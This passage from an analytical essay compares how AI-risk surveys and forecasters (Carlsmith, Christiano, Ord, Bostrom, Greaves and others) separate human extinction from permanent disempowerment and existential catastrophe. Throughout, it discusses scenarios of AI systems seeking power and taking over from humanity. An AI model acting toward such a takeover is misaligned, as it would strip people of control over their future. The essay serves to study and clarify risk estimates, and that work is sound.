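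The organisers' wording omits "similarly" and "severe", so C counts more easily than under the AI Impacts phrase. It also doesn't mention AI, so a respondent could include a nuclear war or a natural pandemic, and one did mention nuclear war following a collapse of civilisation. The 25% is therefore not strictly a probability of doom from AI, although most attendees presumably had AI in mind.

The poll is valuable mainly for its comments, in which respondents explain what they counted. One put extinction below 10% but saw a "significant chance" of permanent disempowerment, adding that this might not make the future bad. For this person, most of the combined probability of extinction or disempowerment may lie in outcomes that people survive.

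Other respondents defined disempowerment differently. One wouldn't use the term if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with no present-day humans around. On that view, A might not be disempowerment if the AIs went on to build what humans would have wanted, though it would still count as extinction. Another required that humanity lose control and that few or none of its values survive, which would exclude a deliberate handover to a successor species that shared many human values. C could count as disempowerment or not, depending on what the AIs do with the rest of the universe.

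People also disagreed about whether extinction and permanent disempowerment are separate outcomes. One person thought full extinction would be "fairly hard" and questioned what permanent disempowerment means, asking how much control most people have over their lives even now. Another thought that giving up control would probably end in extinction anyway. A combined probability consists mostly of outcomes that humans survive if the first person is right, but is close to a probability of extinction if the second is.

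The question also doesn't specify whether a permanent dictatorship counts. This matters especially for this group because 43 of the 59 wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power. Some of them may have included that risk in their answers while others left it out.

A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, shown them influential memos defending those ideas, and then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. The critic estimated that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. An organiser accepted that the event selected for certain views but doubted that the memos had much effect, since many people had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter said that people who think the danger is small or distant seldom become AI safety leaders. The poll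 therefore doesn't measure how worried experts in general are. The selection matters less for the comments, which show that even people from the same circle, reading the same short question, gave probabilities for different events.

### An added assumption at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 took an anonymous poll on their phones both before and after the event. Kestin and Soares (2026) published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

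The Harvard question repeats the general AI Impacts question word for word, then adds an instruction: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." The answer is therefore a conditional probability. Someone who gives disaster a 60% chance if companies go unchecked and a 10% chance if governments step in, and who thinks these two scenarios equally likely, has an overall figure of 35%, but the correct answer to the Harvard question is still 60%.

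Respondents chose from seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range before the talk to the 60–80% range afterwards, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoints. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. As in the AI Impacts survey, a fairly small number of people pushed the median over a boundary between ranges.

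The audience's 50% before the talk is ten times the researchers' 5%, and we can't tell why from the study. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are probably more worried than most, and they answered more than two years later under a more alarming assumption. The lowest range they could choose was also "under 5%". Some of the increase after the talk may come from politeness or social pressure, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. The audience had heard a case for literal extinction, but a listener who came away expecting only a permanent loss of control could have raised their answer just as much.

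### "Catastrophic risks" without a definition

Some surveys don't use probabilities. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with experience in machine learning how much they agreed with nine statements. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43% agreed that "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

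These percentages add up to 120, so if everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both. The two answers are consistent, because a person may think a danger is exaggerated and still want engineers to worry about it. The experts may also have had different catastrophes in mind, because Field left the term undefined. One expert might count a disaster on the scale of F, while another might be thinking only of A.

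Agreement with these statements can't be turned into a P(doom), because a 1% chance of B is enough to justify concern and so is a 50% chance. The survey is more useful for explaining why researchers disagree. Field found two clusters of opinion, one that AI is a tool people can control and the other that it is an agent they can't. About 35% of the experts agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Anybody who firmly believes this should give outcomes B and C almost no probability, however the question defines doom.

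Field also renames the joined event, summarising the AI Impacts result as roughly 40% of respondents seeing more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes". Readers who know that term from forecasting tournaments would take it to mean the death of a tenth of humanity. On that reading, E would seem to count and C would not, whereas the AI Impacts wording excludes E and leaves C open.

### Example odds

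The largest effect of wording on record comes from a question about AI extinction, not disempowerment. In 2023, the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute reported a survey of college graduates as part of their work on the existential risk tournament. They showed some participants the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". These participants gave far lower estimates than others who answered in a different way. Grace and colleagues describe the gap as nearly six orders of magnitude, and *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) puts it at a factor of 750,000. Dividing 5% by that factor gives about 1 in 15 million.

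Probably neither format is neutral. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5% looks small, so someone who means "very unlikely" may choose it without intending 1 in 20. Next to the lightning example, 1 in 1,000 looks alarmingly high. The experiment also introduced the example odds and the "1 in X" format together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Grace doubts that the effect undermines her survey. She argues that a researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, and those answers are hard to explain as failed attempts to express tiny probabilities. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had probably met other examples of rare events, gave answers similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. She also notes that, as far as she knows, the effect has been found only once, and that the lower answers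 aren't necessarily better.

Her arguments are fairly convincing for AI researchers, who work with numbers, but weaker for the public. The graduates' answers suggest that many people have no particular probability of extinction in mind until asked, and then take their sense of scale from the question. Splitting extinction from disempowerment wouldn't fix that, because even with a perfect definition of doom, the answers could still mostly reflect the examples in the question.

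### What a joined answer still tells us

A joined answer does put a limit on extinction. Write J for the joined event and X for extinction. Every case of X is also a case of J, so

P(J) = P(X) + P(J without X),

and P(X) can be anything from zero up to P(J). A researcher who answers 5% may give extinction 5% and every survivable outcome nothing. Another may give extinction 0.1% and disempowerment 4.9%, and so expect some humans to survive 98% of the disasters that the question covers.

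If every respondent to the general version had also given a coherent probability of extinction alone, each would have given the same number or a lower one, so the median could be no higher than 5% and the mean no higher than 16.2%. But a real survey about extinction alone might still draw higher answers than the general version, as the control version did despite being narrower.

The 2-point difference between the 5% for the 100-year version and the 3% that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave for extinction can't be read as the probability of disempowerment. Different people answered the two questions, the deadlines differed, and subtracting medians is no more reliable than dividing them.

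An answer to the joined question doesn't limit how likely the respondent thinks disempowerment is, because respondents decide for themselves how much of it to count. Someone who thinks a bloodless takeover is far milder than extinction could believe such a takeover is 60% likely and still truthfully answer 5%.

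## Existential catastrophe without extinction

The AI Impacts question left respondents to decide when a loss of power is as bad as extinction. Philosophers have tried to specify this more precisely in their definitions of existential catastrophe. Someone who uses these definitions can assign existential catastrophe a much higher probability than extinction.

### Definitions based on potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea, defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 definition covers the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth, and also any lasting and severe loss of its potential for "desirable future development". He needed "premature" because all life will end eventually, and "desirable"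 because a civilisation could be enormous and still worthless. Both definitions refer to intelligent life from Earth rather than to humans, so the potential of a thinking machine built on Earth also counts.

The 2002 paper sorts existential disasters into four classes. Three are defined using the word "posthuman", which here means having far greater abilities than people have today.

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
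|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | A badly programmed superintelligence annihilates humankind |
| Crunch | Human life continues but never becomes posthuman | A world government permanently stops progress |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arrives but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable | A flawed superintelligence takes over and pursues its faulty goals |
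| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value | Evolution erodes our core values |

Bostrom's earlier list of existential risks includes superintelligence twice, once as a "bang" that kills everyone and once as a "shriek" that may not. In 2013 he renamed the classes other than extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity never reaches technological maturity. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches it, but in a way that is hopelessly defective. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches it in good condition but later ruins its prospects.

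Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. The figure has no deadline and covers every cause and all four classes, so it is not a probability of extinction or of doom from AI.

Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020) defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is close to Bostrom's definition. Ord divides such catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but locked into a terrible form "with little or no value". The outcome doesn't have to look terrible at first. A 2020 post for Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes Ord's view that locking in the present state of the world would qualify if our potential greatly exceeds it. Ord compares this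 to parents deciding not to educate their child, who doesn't suffer at the time but may lose most of what their life could have been.

### Definitions based on expected value

Bostrom's word "permanent" makes it hard to classify a disaster that leaves a small chance of recovery. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. If we call the takeover an existential catastrophe, a later escape would show that the loss wasn't permanent, but if we don't, we leave out exactly the kind of event the term was meant for.

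Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and a future under a totalitarian regime is worth nothing. If humanity was almost certain to stay free, a takeover with a 1% chance of escape cuts the expected value from about 100 to 1. The takeover is a catastrophe when it happens, even if humanity later escapes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count the escape as a separate event, which they call an existential eucatastrophe.

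The expected-value definition makes outcome B easier to classify. The survivors can't know that they will never regain control, but under this definition the outcome counts as an existential catastrophe if their chance of recovery is very small.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the candidate definitions and ends up near this one. An event is an existential catastrophe, on her account, if

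V(before) − V(after) > α × (V(before) − V(extinct)),

where V(before) is the expected value of the future without assuming the event, V(after) is the expected value if the event happens, V(extinct) is the expected value if humanity painlessly died out at once, and α is a large fraction. Extinction is thus the yardstick, and other events qualify if they are close to as bad. People who don't think extinction would be very bad need a different yardstick, as Greaves acknowledges, though even they may want a word for a permanent tyranny.

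One choice in a definition of this kind is whether to judge an event by its actual results or by what anyone could have expected. By the first standard, helping a stranger across the road could be an existential catastrophe if it changed who was born and one of those people became a permanent dictator a century later. Greaves finds that a little strange, though not obviously wrong.

Another choice is whether learning bad news can itself count as a catastrophe. If a dictatorship used AI to make itself permanent and only its inner circle knew, other people's estimates of the future's value would fall sharply when they found out. Under a definition based on those estimates, the discovery itself would be a catastrophe. Greaves prefers to consider what the discovery would cause. Learning about the lock-in doesn't cause it, so only the takeover counts. The distinction would matter for a slow loss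 of influence, which people might notice only long after it had become irreversible.

She also tries to find a workable meaning for "potential". If it means the best future still possible, a dictatorship that humanity has a 1% chance of escaping doesn't reduce it at all. If it means how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could, the definition of existential catastrophe excludes many dictatorships and other disasters that happen because people don't act wisely. She concludes that the sensible reading of "potential" is expected value.

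Under the formula, forecasters who agree about what an outcome would be like can disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe. Suppose the best future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0 and an AI takeover that kills no one is worth 5. An optimist who sees a 10% chance of the takeover and a 90% chance of the best future starts from an expected value of 90.5, so the takeover destroys 94% of it. A pessimist with the probabilities reversed starts from 14.5, and the takeover destroys 66% of it. If α is 90%, the takeover is an existential catastrophe only for the optimist. A definition that compares each outcome with the best possible future avoids this problem.

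### Outcomes B, C and D

Here is how the three survivable losses of control fare under the main definitions.

| Outcome | Bostrom | Ord | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: takeover, 70% die | yes, as a crunch or a shriek | yes, as a collapse or a dystopia | yes, unless the AIs' own future is very valuable |
| C: bloodless takeover, richer humans, no space settlement | yes, if the AIs waste what humans lose | probably, because humanity stays far below its potential | depends on α and on the AIs' future |
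| D: gradual loss of influence | yes if irrevocable, most like a whimper | yes, from the point of no return | yes over the whole period, but perhaps no single event |

These definitions differ most from ordinary speech in case C. Humans in that case grow richer but lose the rest of the reachable universe (about four billion galaxies by one common estimate) and any say in what happens there.

Ord doesn't treat every AI takeover as an existential catastrophe, though on his account a takeover is strong evidence of one. In the chapter on AI, which *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces, he writes that a takeover "needn't involve the extinction of humanity" but could "easily" still be an existential catastrophe. He adds that, with luck, it might leave us with a good or decent outcome.

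In outcome D, it is hard to identify a single event as the catastrophe. If humanity's prospects shrink by 2% a year for fifty years, only 36% of their original value remains, but no single year contains a large loss. One of Greaves's candidate definitions handles this case well because it compares the expected value at two dates, using objective chances instead of anyone's beliefs. The 64% loss over the fifty years would count if the threshold α were 50%, but not if it were 90%.

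Under these definitions, even outcome A, in which everyone dies after a takeover, might not be an existential catastrophe. Greaves's best definition in terms of extinction refers to "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" rather than to *Homo sapiens*. If the AIs were sentient and flourished, that life would not have died out. She adds that even AIs without feelings might create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Counting A as an existential catastrophe, as is usual, therefore assumes that the AIs' future would be worth little. Most people who publish estimates make that assumption without mentioning it, and it guarantees that their probability of existential catastrophe is at least as high as their probability of human extinction.

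### How much of the future has to be lost

There is no agreed threshold for how much of its potential humanity must lose for an outcome to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests that this share, α, might be 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, specifying only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Convergence Analysis proposed adding "the vast majority" to Ord's definition to make this explicit. In online discussions, one person read Bostrom's wording as covering a loss of 10%, while another counted only losses above about 99.999%, because a future with 1% of our potential could still be unbelievably good.

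The choice can change a forecast a lot. Take an imaginary forecaster with these beliefs:

| What happens | Share of potential lost | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 100% | 5% |
| Humans keep one solar system | almost 100% | 25% |
| Humans keep a small part of the universe | 95% | 10% |
| Humans share the universe with AIs | 60% | 20% |
| Humans keep nearly everything | under 10% | 40% |

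If an existential catastrophe means losing more than half of our potential, this person's probability of one is 60%. With a threshold of 90% it is 40%, and with a threshold of 99% it is 30%. Their probability of extinction is 5% under all three definitions.

Raising the threshold further, to 99.999%, wouldn't change the 30%. At about 100 billion stars per galaxy, one star out of four billion galaxies is one in 4 × 10²⁰, so a future like C counts as an existential catastrophe under any threshold anyone has proposed. This assumes that value grows in proportion to resources. Someone who thinks ten billion people living well for a very long time already achieves most of what matters would say C keeps most of our potential, and would get a much lower probability from the same forecast.

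Permanence matters for the same reason. According to *The precipice*, the expansion of the universe carries only about one five-billionth of the galaxies we could reach out of range each year. If we waited a thousand years before leaving the solar system, we would lose about one five-millionth of what we could reach, but if we never left, we would lose almost all of it.

### A 20% P(doom) and a 90% chance of existential catastrophe

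In 2025 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, argued that a person can consistently hold both of these figures. He started from Bostrom's definition and a case much like C, in which AIs leave humanity the solar system and take the galaxies. Nesov considers this clearly an existential catastrophe, though many people wouldn't call it doom. If someone counts only the most extreme outcomes as doom and puts P(doom) at 20%, the other 80% can still consist mostly of futures in which humanity survives with a tiny share of what it could have had. If those futures have a probability of 70 to 78%, the probability of an existential catastrophe is 90 to 98%.

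He takes such futures seriously because a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by sparing humanity, and might do so even if it cared about us only slightly. It would have to give up a great deal to let humanity have the galaxies.

Nesov thinks the ambiguity misleads people in both directions. Someone can defend a low P(doom), which is fairly easy, and let listeners conclude that humanity's future is safe. Someone else can announce a very high P(doom) that includes moderate disempowerment and let listeners think nearly all of it is extinction. He mentions an interview in which Ben Mann of Anthropic put "x-risk" at 0 to 10%. Nesov says this was an unusually optimistic claim if Mann meant the term in Bostrom's sense. He advises people to drop the word "doom" and say how likely they think permanent disempowerment is.

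The logic is sound, but it only shows that the two numbers are compatible. Someone who expects humans to stay in control in nearly all futures without doom could just as consistently give 20% for doom and 22% for existential catastrophe. The 90 to 98% estimate depends on a forecast that AIs will almost always end up controlling the universe.

People who replied to Nesov mostly objected to his standard of comparison. One wrote that ordinary people judge a future by comparing it with the present, and that it would be absurd to put the loss of galaxies we never had in the same category as everyone's violent death. Nesov answered that humanity is the only intelligent life we know of and has a real prospect of reaching those galaxies, so that prospect is part of our present situation until someone builds an AI that can take them. Another commenter doubted this, because even without advanced AI,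 humanity might destroy itself some other way, find its route into space blocked by debris, or decide that other galaxies would take too many resources to reach. It seems odd to call a flourishing civilisation doomed because it chose not to expand to other galaxies.

The second complaint was about the word "existential". When people call a war existential for a country, they mean that the country could cease to exist, not that it might grow more slowly. Bostrom's defenders replied that English already has the word "extinction", and that people who care about the whole future need a name for the larger category. Both sides have a point, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord offer a sensible compromise, which is to use "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means, because everybody understands it. C still has no plain name, which is perhaps why it is so often left out of the discussion.

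A more technical objection is that an AI civilisation could fulfil the potential that humans lost, because Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life from Earth. One commenter argued that AIs which chose to leave us the solar system would have to share some of our values, and would therefore probably do broadly good things elsewhere too. But AIs might spare us without sharing our values, because it would take few resources or because they hope that something stronger will one day spare them. Still, the objection weakens Nesov's claim that his example is clearly an existential catastrophe, since that depends on what the AIs do with the galaxies. Bostrom's definition certainly applies if they fill them with paperclips, but it may not if they fill them with happy and interesting lives.

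*Democratising Risk* also criticises the definitions on political grounds. It calls Bostrom's "techno-utopian" and regards the expected-value versions as very similar, because they treat failure to realise a vast technological future as a catastrophe in itself. Readers who don't share that vision may still fear B and D, but have little reason to accept a probability that comes mostly from C.

Bostrom had already noted in 2002 that what counts as an existential disaster depends on what people want from the future, a problem he left unsolved. Many of us would like to live to see a posthuman world. If a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people alive today, he wrote, then even a smooth transition eighty years later would be an existential disaster, because almost all of us would have died before it arrived.

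### Ord's one in ten

Ord made the best-known estimate that uses this concept. In his book, he put the probability of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six from all causes and about one in ten from AI that isn't aligned with human values.

Ord explained the one in ten in a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He gave a 50% chance that we create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If we do, he thought we had an 80% chance of coming through the transition still in charge of our future, and so a 20% chance of not doing so. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.2 gives 10%, the probability that this is when "we lost control of the future in a negative way".

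That calculation doesn't require anyone to die. The 10% includes A, B and any version of C or D bad enough to destroy most of our potential. Ord didn't say how he would divide it. If he thought a quarter of these disasters would kill everyone, his probability of extinction from AI would be 2.5%, and if he thought nearly all would, it would be close to 10%.

People still often report Ord's figure as a probability of extinction. The 80,000 Hours page lists "unaligned AI causing human extinction" as the subject of his estimate. The mistake is easy to make because Ord said in the interview that we might "survive that transition", and most listeners will take surviving to mean staying alive. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), a shortened version of the chapter on AI, made the mistake easier by leaving out the passage in which he says that a takeover need not kill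 everyone. *Critical review of The Precipice* disputes Ord's numbers but correctly describes them as probabilities of existential catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a more detailed estimate in 2021. He broke the argument for existential risk from AI into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. His argument concerns AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would help them.

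| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and have a large impact, for example over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
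| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first four premises give about a 14% chance of an extremely expensive failure. In more than half of these cases, or about 8% overall, humanity keeps control. An outcome like E could fall within that 8% if power-seeking AIs caused it, and so could an F that cost over a trillion dollars.

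A, B and C all satisfy the fifth premise of Carlsmith's argument. D satisfies it only if the AIs took humanity's influence by seeking power for themselves. The argument wouldn't cover a case where people gradually handed their decisions to obedient systems that nobody was really directing, even if the result were permanent.

None of Carlsmith's six premises specifies how many people die. Two readers could accept all six of his probabilities, and the resulting 5%, even if one expected every takeover to kill everyone and the other expected every takeover to kill no one.

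The disagreement about C belongs in Carlsmith's sixth premise. He used Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, and his 95% for this premise means he thought permanent disempowerment would almost always destroy most of humanity's potential. Someone who thinks half of all takeovers would leave a good future, for humans or for the AIs, would use 50% instead, which reduces his overall estimate to 2.7%. That change is smaller than the disagreements over whether a takeover will happen.

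Early critics of the draft mostly criticized other parts of it. One thought that Carlsmith's 5% estimate was far too low and that multiplying many probabilities tends to produce a small number, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. Carlsmith replied that a catastrophe could occur even if his second or third premise were false, because people might deploy dangerous systems by accident or build them out of curiosity. He didn't think this accounted for more than half of the risk, and said he would add only a percentage point or two for catastrophes outside his six premises. He was also unsure of the 5% figure, and gave a range from 0.1% to 40%.

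Ord's 10% is about twice Carlsmith's 5.1%, and doubts about whether anyone can build the AI don't explain the gap. Carlsmith gives a 65% chance that the systems become feasible, so his 5.1% implies about an 8% chance of existential catastrophe if they do. Ord gives a 20% chance if we create something more intelligent than humanity. The comparison is rough because Ord's deadline was about fifty years later and his description of the AI was more demanding.

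In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He could have done so only because he had grown more worried about bloodless takeovers, so the increase doesn't show that he had come to think extinction more likely.

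## Estimates that separate AI takeover from human death

Carlsmith's estimate leaves deaths out, but other forecasters give one probability for an AI takeover and another for mass death. An identity of the same form as Sienicki and Sienicki's connects the two. Let T be a takeover and M be mass death, meaning that more than a fixed share of humanity dies. Then

P(M) = P(T) × P(M given T) + P(M without T).

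The first term covers takeovers in which most people die. The second covers wars, engineered pandemics and other disasters in which AIs never take power. Neither term includes the takeovers that most people survive, which have a probability of P(T) × (1 − P(M given T)).

The identity holds for any forecaster with coherent beliefs, as long as T, M and the deadlines stay the same throughout. If M means that more than half of humanity dies, A and B fall under the first term, C is a survivable takeover, and E doesn't appear because it kills only 15% of people. If M means that more than a tenth dies, E falls under the second term.

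### Christiano's figures in full

Paul Christiano's estimates from April 2023 are the best-known example of separating AI takeover from human death. He defined a takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build AIs that share their values or care a lot about helping them. He put its probability at 22%. Takeover by AIs that humans build accounted for 15 percentage points, and the other 7 covered cases where those AIs don't take over but build smarter ones, and a takeover happens later.

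He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeovers account for 11 percentage points of that, and the other 9 come from causes such as more destructive wars and terrorism, which could result directly from AI or from the rapid change that follows it. He wouldn't describe all of these deaths as "from AI", though he doubted that most people would find the distinction comforting.

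His largest figure was a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. This is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for everything else, such as people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

The three totals overlap, but they can be divided into parts that don't.

| What happens | Probability | Part of the 22%? | Part of the 20%? | Part of the 46%? |
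|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, and most people die within ten years | 11% | yes | yes | yes |
| Takeover, but most people don't die in that time | 11% | yes | no | yes |
| No takeover, but most people die | 9% | no | yes | yes |
| Neither, but humanity ruins its future another way | 15% | no | no | yes |
| None of these | 54% | no | no | no |

The second and fourth rows add up to 26%, so more than half of the 46% consists of futures that most people survive, at least for the first ten years. Some people may survive in the other rows too. Christiano told a commenter that he had intended "most humans die" to mean more than half of humanity, so Outcome B counts towards the 20% even though some people survive.

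He also said that the 20% was fairly close to his estimate of the expected share of humanity killed. The two numbers would be equal if every disaster killed either everyone or no one. If the disasters that kill most people killed 80% of humanity on average, they would contribute 16 percentage points to the expected share, and smaller disasters would have to contribute the other four for the two numbers to match.

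In a post written to prevent confusion, Christiano used the 9% for two different events, calling it the chance that "most humans die" in one place and "additional extinction probability" in another. He later acknowledged the imprecision and said he had implicitly assumed that the two were about equally likely outside a takeover.

The 46% also includes every takeover, although Christiano wrote that a takeover "may not even be an objectively terrible future". Carlsmith allows a 5% chance that disempowerment wouldn't be an existential catastrophe. Applying that allowance here would lower the total by only about one percentage point.

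Another commenter objected that a future can be neither good nor irreversibly bad. For example, an immortal dictator with AI enforcers might oppress everyone for a thousand years and then fall, and humanity might still do very well afterward. Christiano's 54% can therefore include futures with centuries of oppression.

### Why 11 divided by 22 is only approximate

A commenter concluded from Christiano's estimates that at least half of AI takeovers would kill most people. Christiano gave a 22% chance of a takeover and an 11% chance of one that kills most people within ten years of powerful AI. The 22% has no time limit, so any chance of a takeover that kills most people later would raise the share above half. If that chance were 3%, for example, the share would be 14 ÷ 22, or 64%.

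Christiano thought almost all of the takeover risk fell within the ten years, but said his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction. Even if he is right about the timing of takeovers, some mismatch would remain, because a takeover could happen in the ninth year and most of the deaths in the twelfth.

Rounding matters more, because Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures" and said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Taken literally, half a digit is a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so 22% could stand for anything from about 12% to 39%, and 20% for anything from 11% to 36%. The two figures therefore don't show that he thought takeover likelier than mass death, and the division supports nothing more precise than "about half".

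He said that only the 15% for takeover by human-built AIs had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. His probabilities of death were guesses about a question he had thought about "a bit in passing".

### Other forecasters who split the question

A reply under Christiano's post reached similar totals by a different route. The commenter set aside a 33% chance that the future wouldn't fit any of the categories, then divided the remaining 67%. A tenth of it went to existentially bad misuse of AI, such as weapons. For the rest, the commenter gave a 60% chance that people would solve alignment before AIs could take over the world, and a 40% chance that the takeover would come first. The steps give

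- takeover: 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 24%
- misuse: 0.67 × 0.1 ≈ 7%
- a fine outcome: 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 36%.

The first two add up to a P(doom) of 31%. In about half of the takeovers the commenter imagined, many humans live "pretty reasonable lives", so the commenter put the probability of everyone dying at 15 to 20%. The identity gives a matching figure, since half of 24% plus the 7% for misuse is 19%. The commenter thought the world was robust enough that someone would have to actively try to derail it, and so saw less danger outside takeovers than Christiano did.

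Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, put a much higher probability on human extinction without a sudden takeover. In 2024 he gave a 35% chance that a loss-of-control event would cause human extinction within about 25 years. He added 50% for what he calls industrial dehumanisation, in which an economy that no longer needs people gradually stops keeping them alive, for a total of 85%. Loss of control therefore accounts for less than half of his estimate. Industrial dehumanisation begins much like outcome D, with people losing influence, but ends in their extinction, so a forecaster who assumes people would survive gradual change would miss it.

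In August 2025, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put his P(doom) at about 12% and the probability of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A LessWrong commenter objected that these figures leave little room for other kinds of doom. Extinction by 2050 makes up at least 75% of Buterin's total, which leaves at most about three percentage points for extinction after 2050 and all other kinds of doom. The commenter's own estimates were 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, so early extinction made up about 17% of the total.

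The two men's extinction figures are almost the same, even though one P(doom) is five times the other. The commenter suspected that Buterin would raise his P(doom) if he thought about survivable outcomes, but keep roughly the same estimate of extinction. That may be right, but Buterin may use "doom" to mean extinction. In that case, the 75% is only a forecast about timing, and he might think a bloodless takeover quite likely without including it in his P(doom).

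In 2026, someone asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for his probability of human extinction in the next ten years. He answered with his probability of an AI takeover in that time, about 35%, and said takeover was the main reason he expected mass deaths. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would kill about half of the people alive in expectation and would have a 25% chance of causing extinction. Multiplying 0.35 by 0.25 gives an extinction probability of about 9%. Buterin's is the same, although Shlegeris's takeover estimate is almost three times Buterin's P(doom). The comparison is rough because the extinctions could happen well after the ten years.

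In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a "point of no return" after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate humanity, he sees "an additional 30% chance" that human potential is permanently curtailed in another way.

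The total depends on what "additional" means. If the 30% applies only to the 80% of futures outside the first 20%, it adds 24 percentage points, for a total of 44%. If it means 30 percentage points on top of the first 20, the total is 50%. The first reading fits the sentence better. Alexander calls the 20% his P(doom), so on either reading his probability of an existential catastrophe is more than twice his P(doom).

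His second category also includes outcomes that people may not survive. Alongside AIs that are only partly misaligned and regimes with abhorrent values, it covers nuclear war and a bioweapon that kills everyone. Readers therefore can't treat the 20% as his full probability of extinction, or the 24% as his probability that people live on without a good future. He would have to split the second category by who survives to get those numbers.

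### Priors from species, inventions and governments

All of these estimates rely on personal judgement. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff looked for a more objective starting point in historical frequencies. He collected reference classes, which are groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble. From each class he estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction, the share of humanity's resources that AI would control, or both. These estimates are priors, meaning starting points that a forecaster should adjust in light of other arguments.

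The table gives his weighted averages for a period of fifty years.

| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Share of resources controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other proposed threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | not estimated |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Governments and companies | not estimated | 20% |
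| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | not estimated |

Three of Freitas-Groff's estimates start from the fact that about half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out after humans arrived. If humans are the right comparison for AI, that suggests a 50% chance of human extinction. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as he knows, the other seven have never driven another species extinct. Dividing 50% by eight gives 6.25%, and dividing it by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. He averaged all three with other figures, such as the effect of introduced mammals on island birds.

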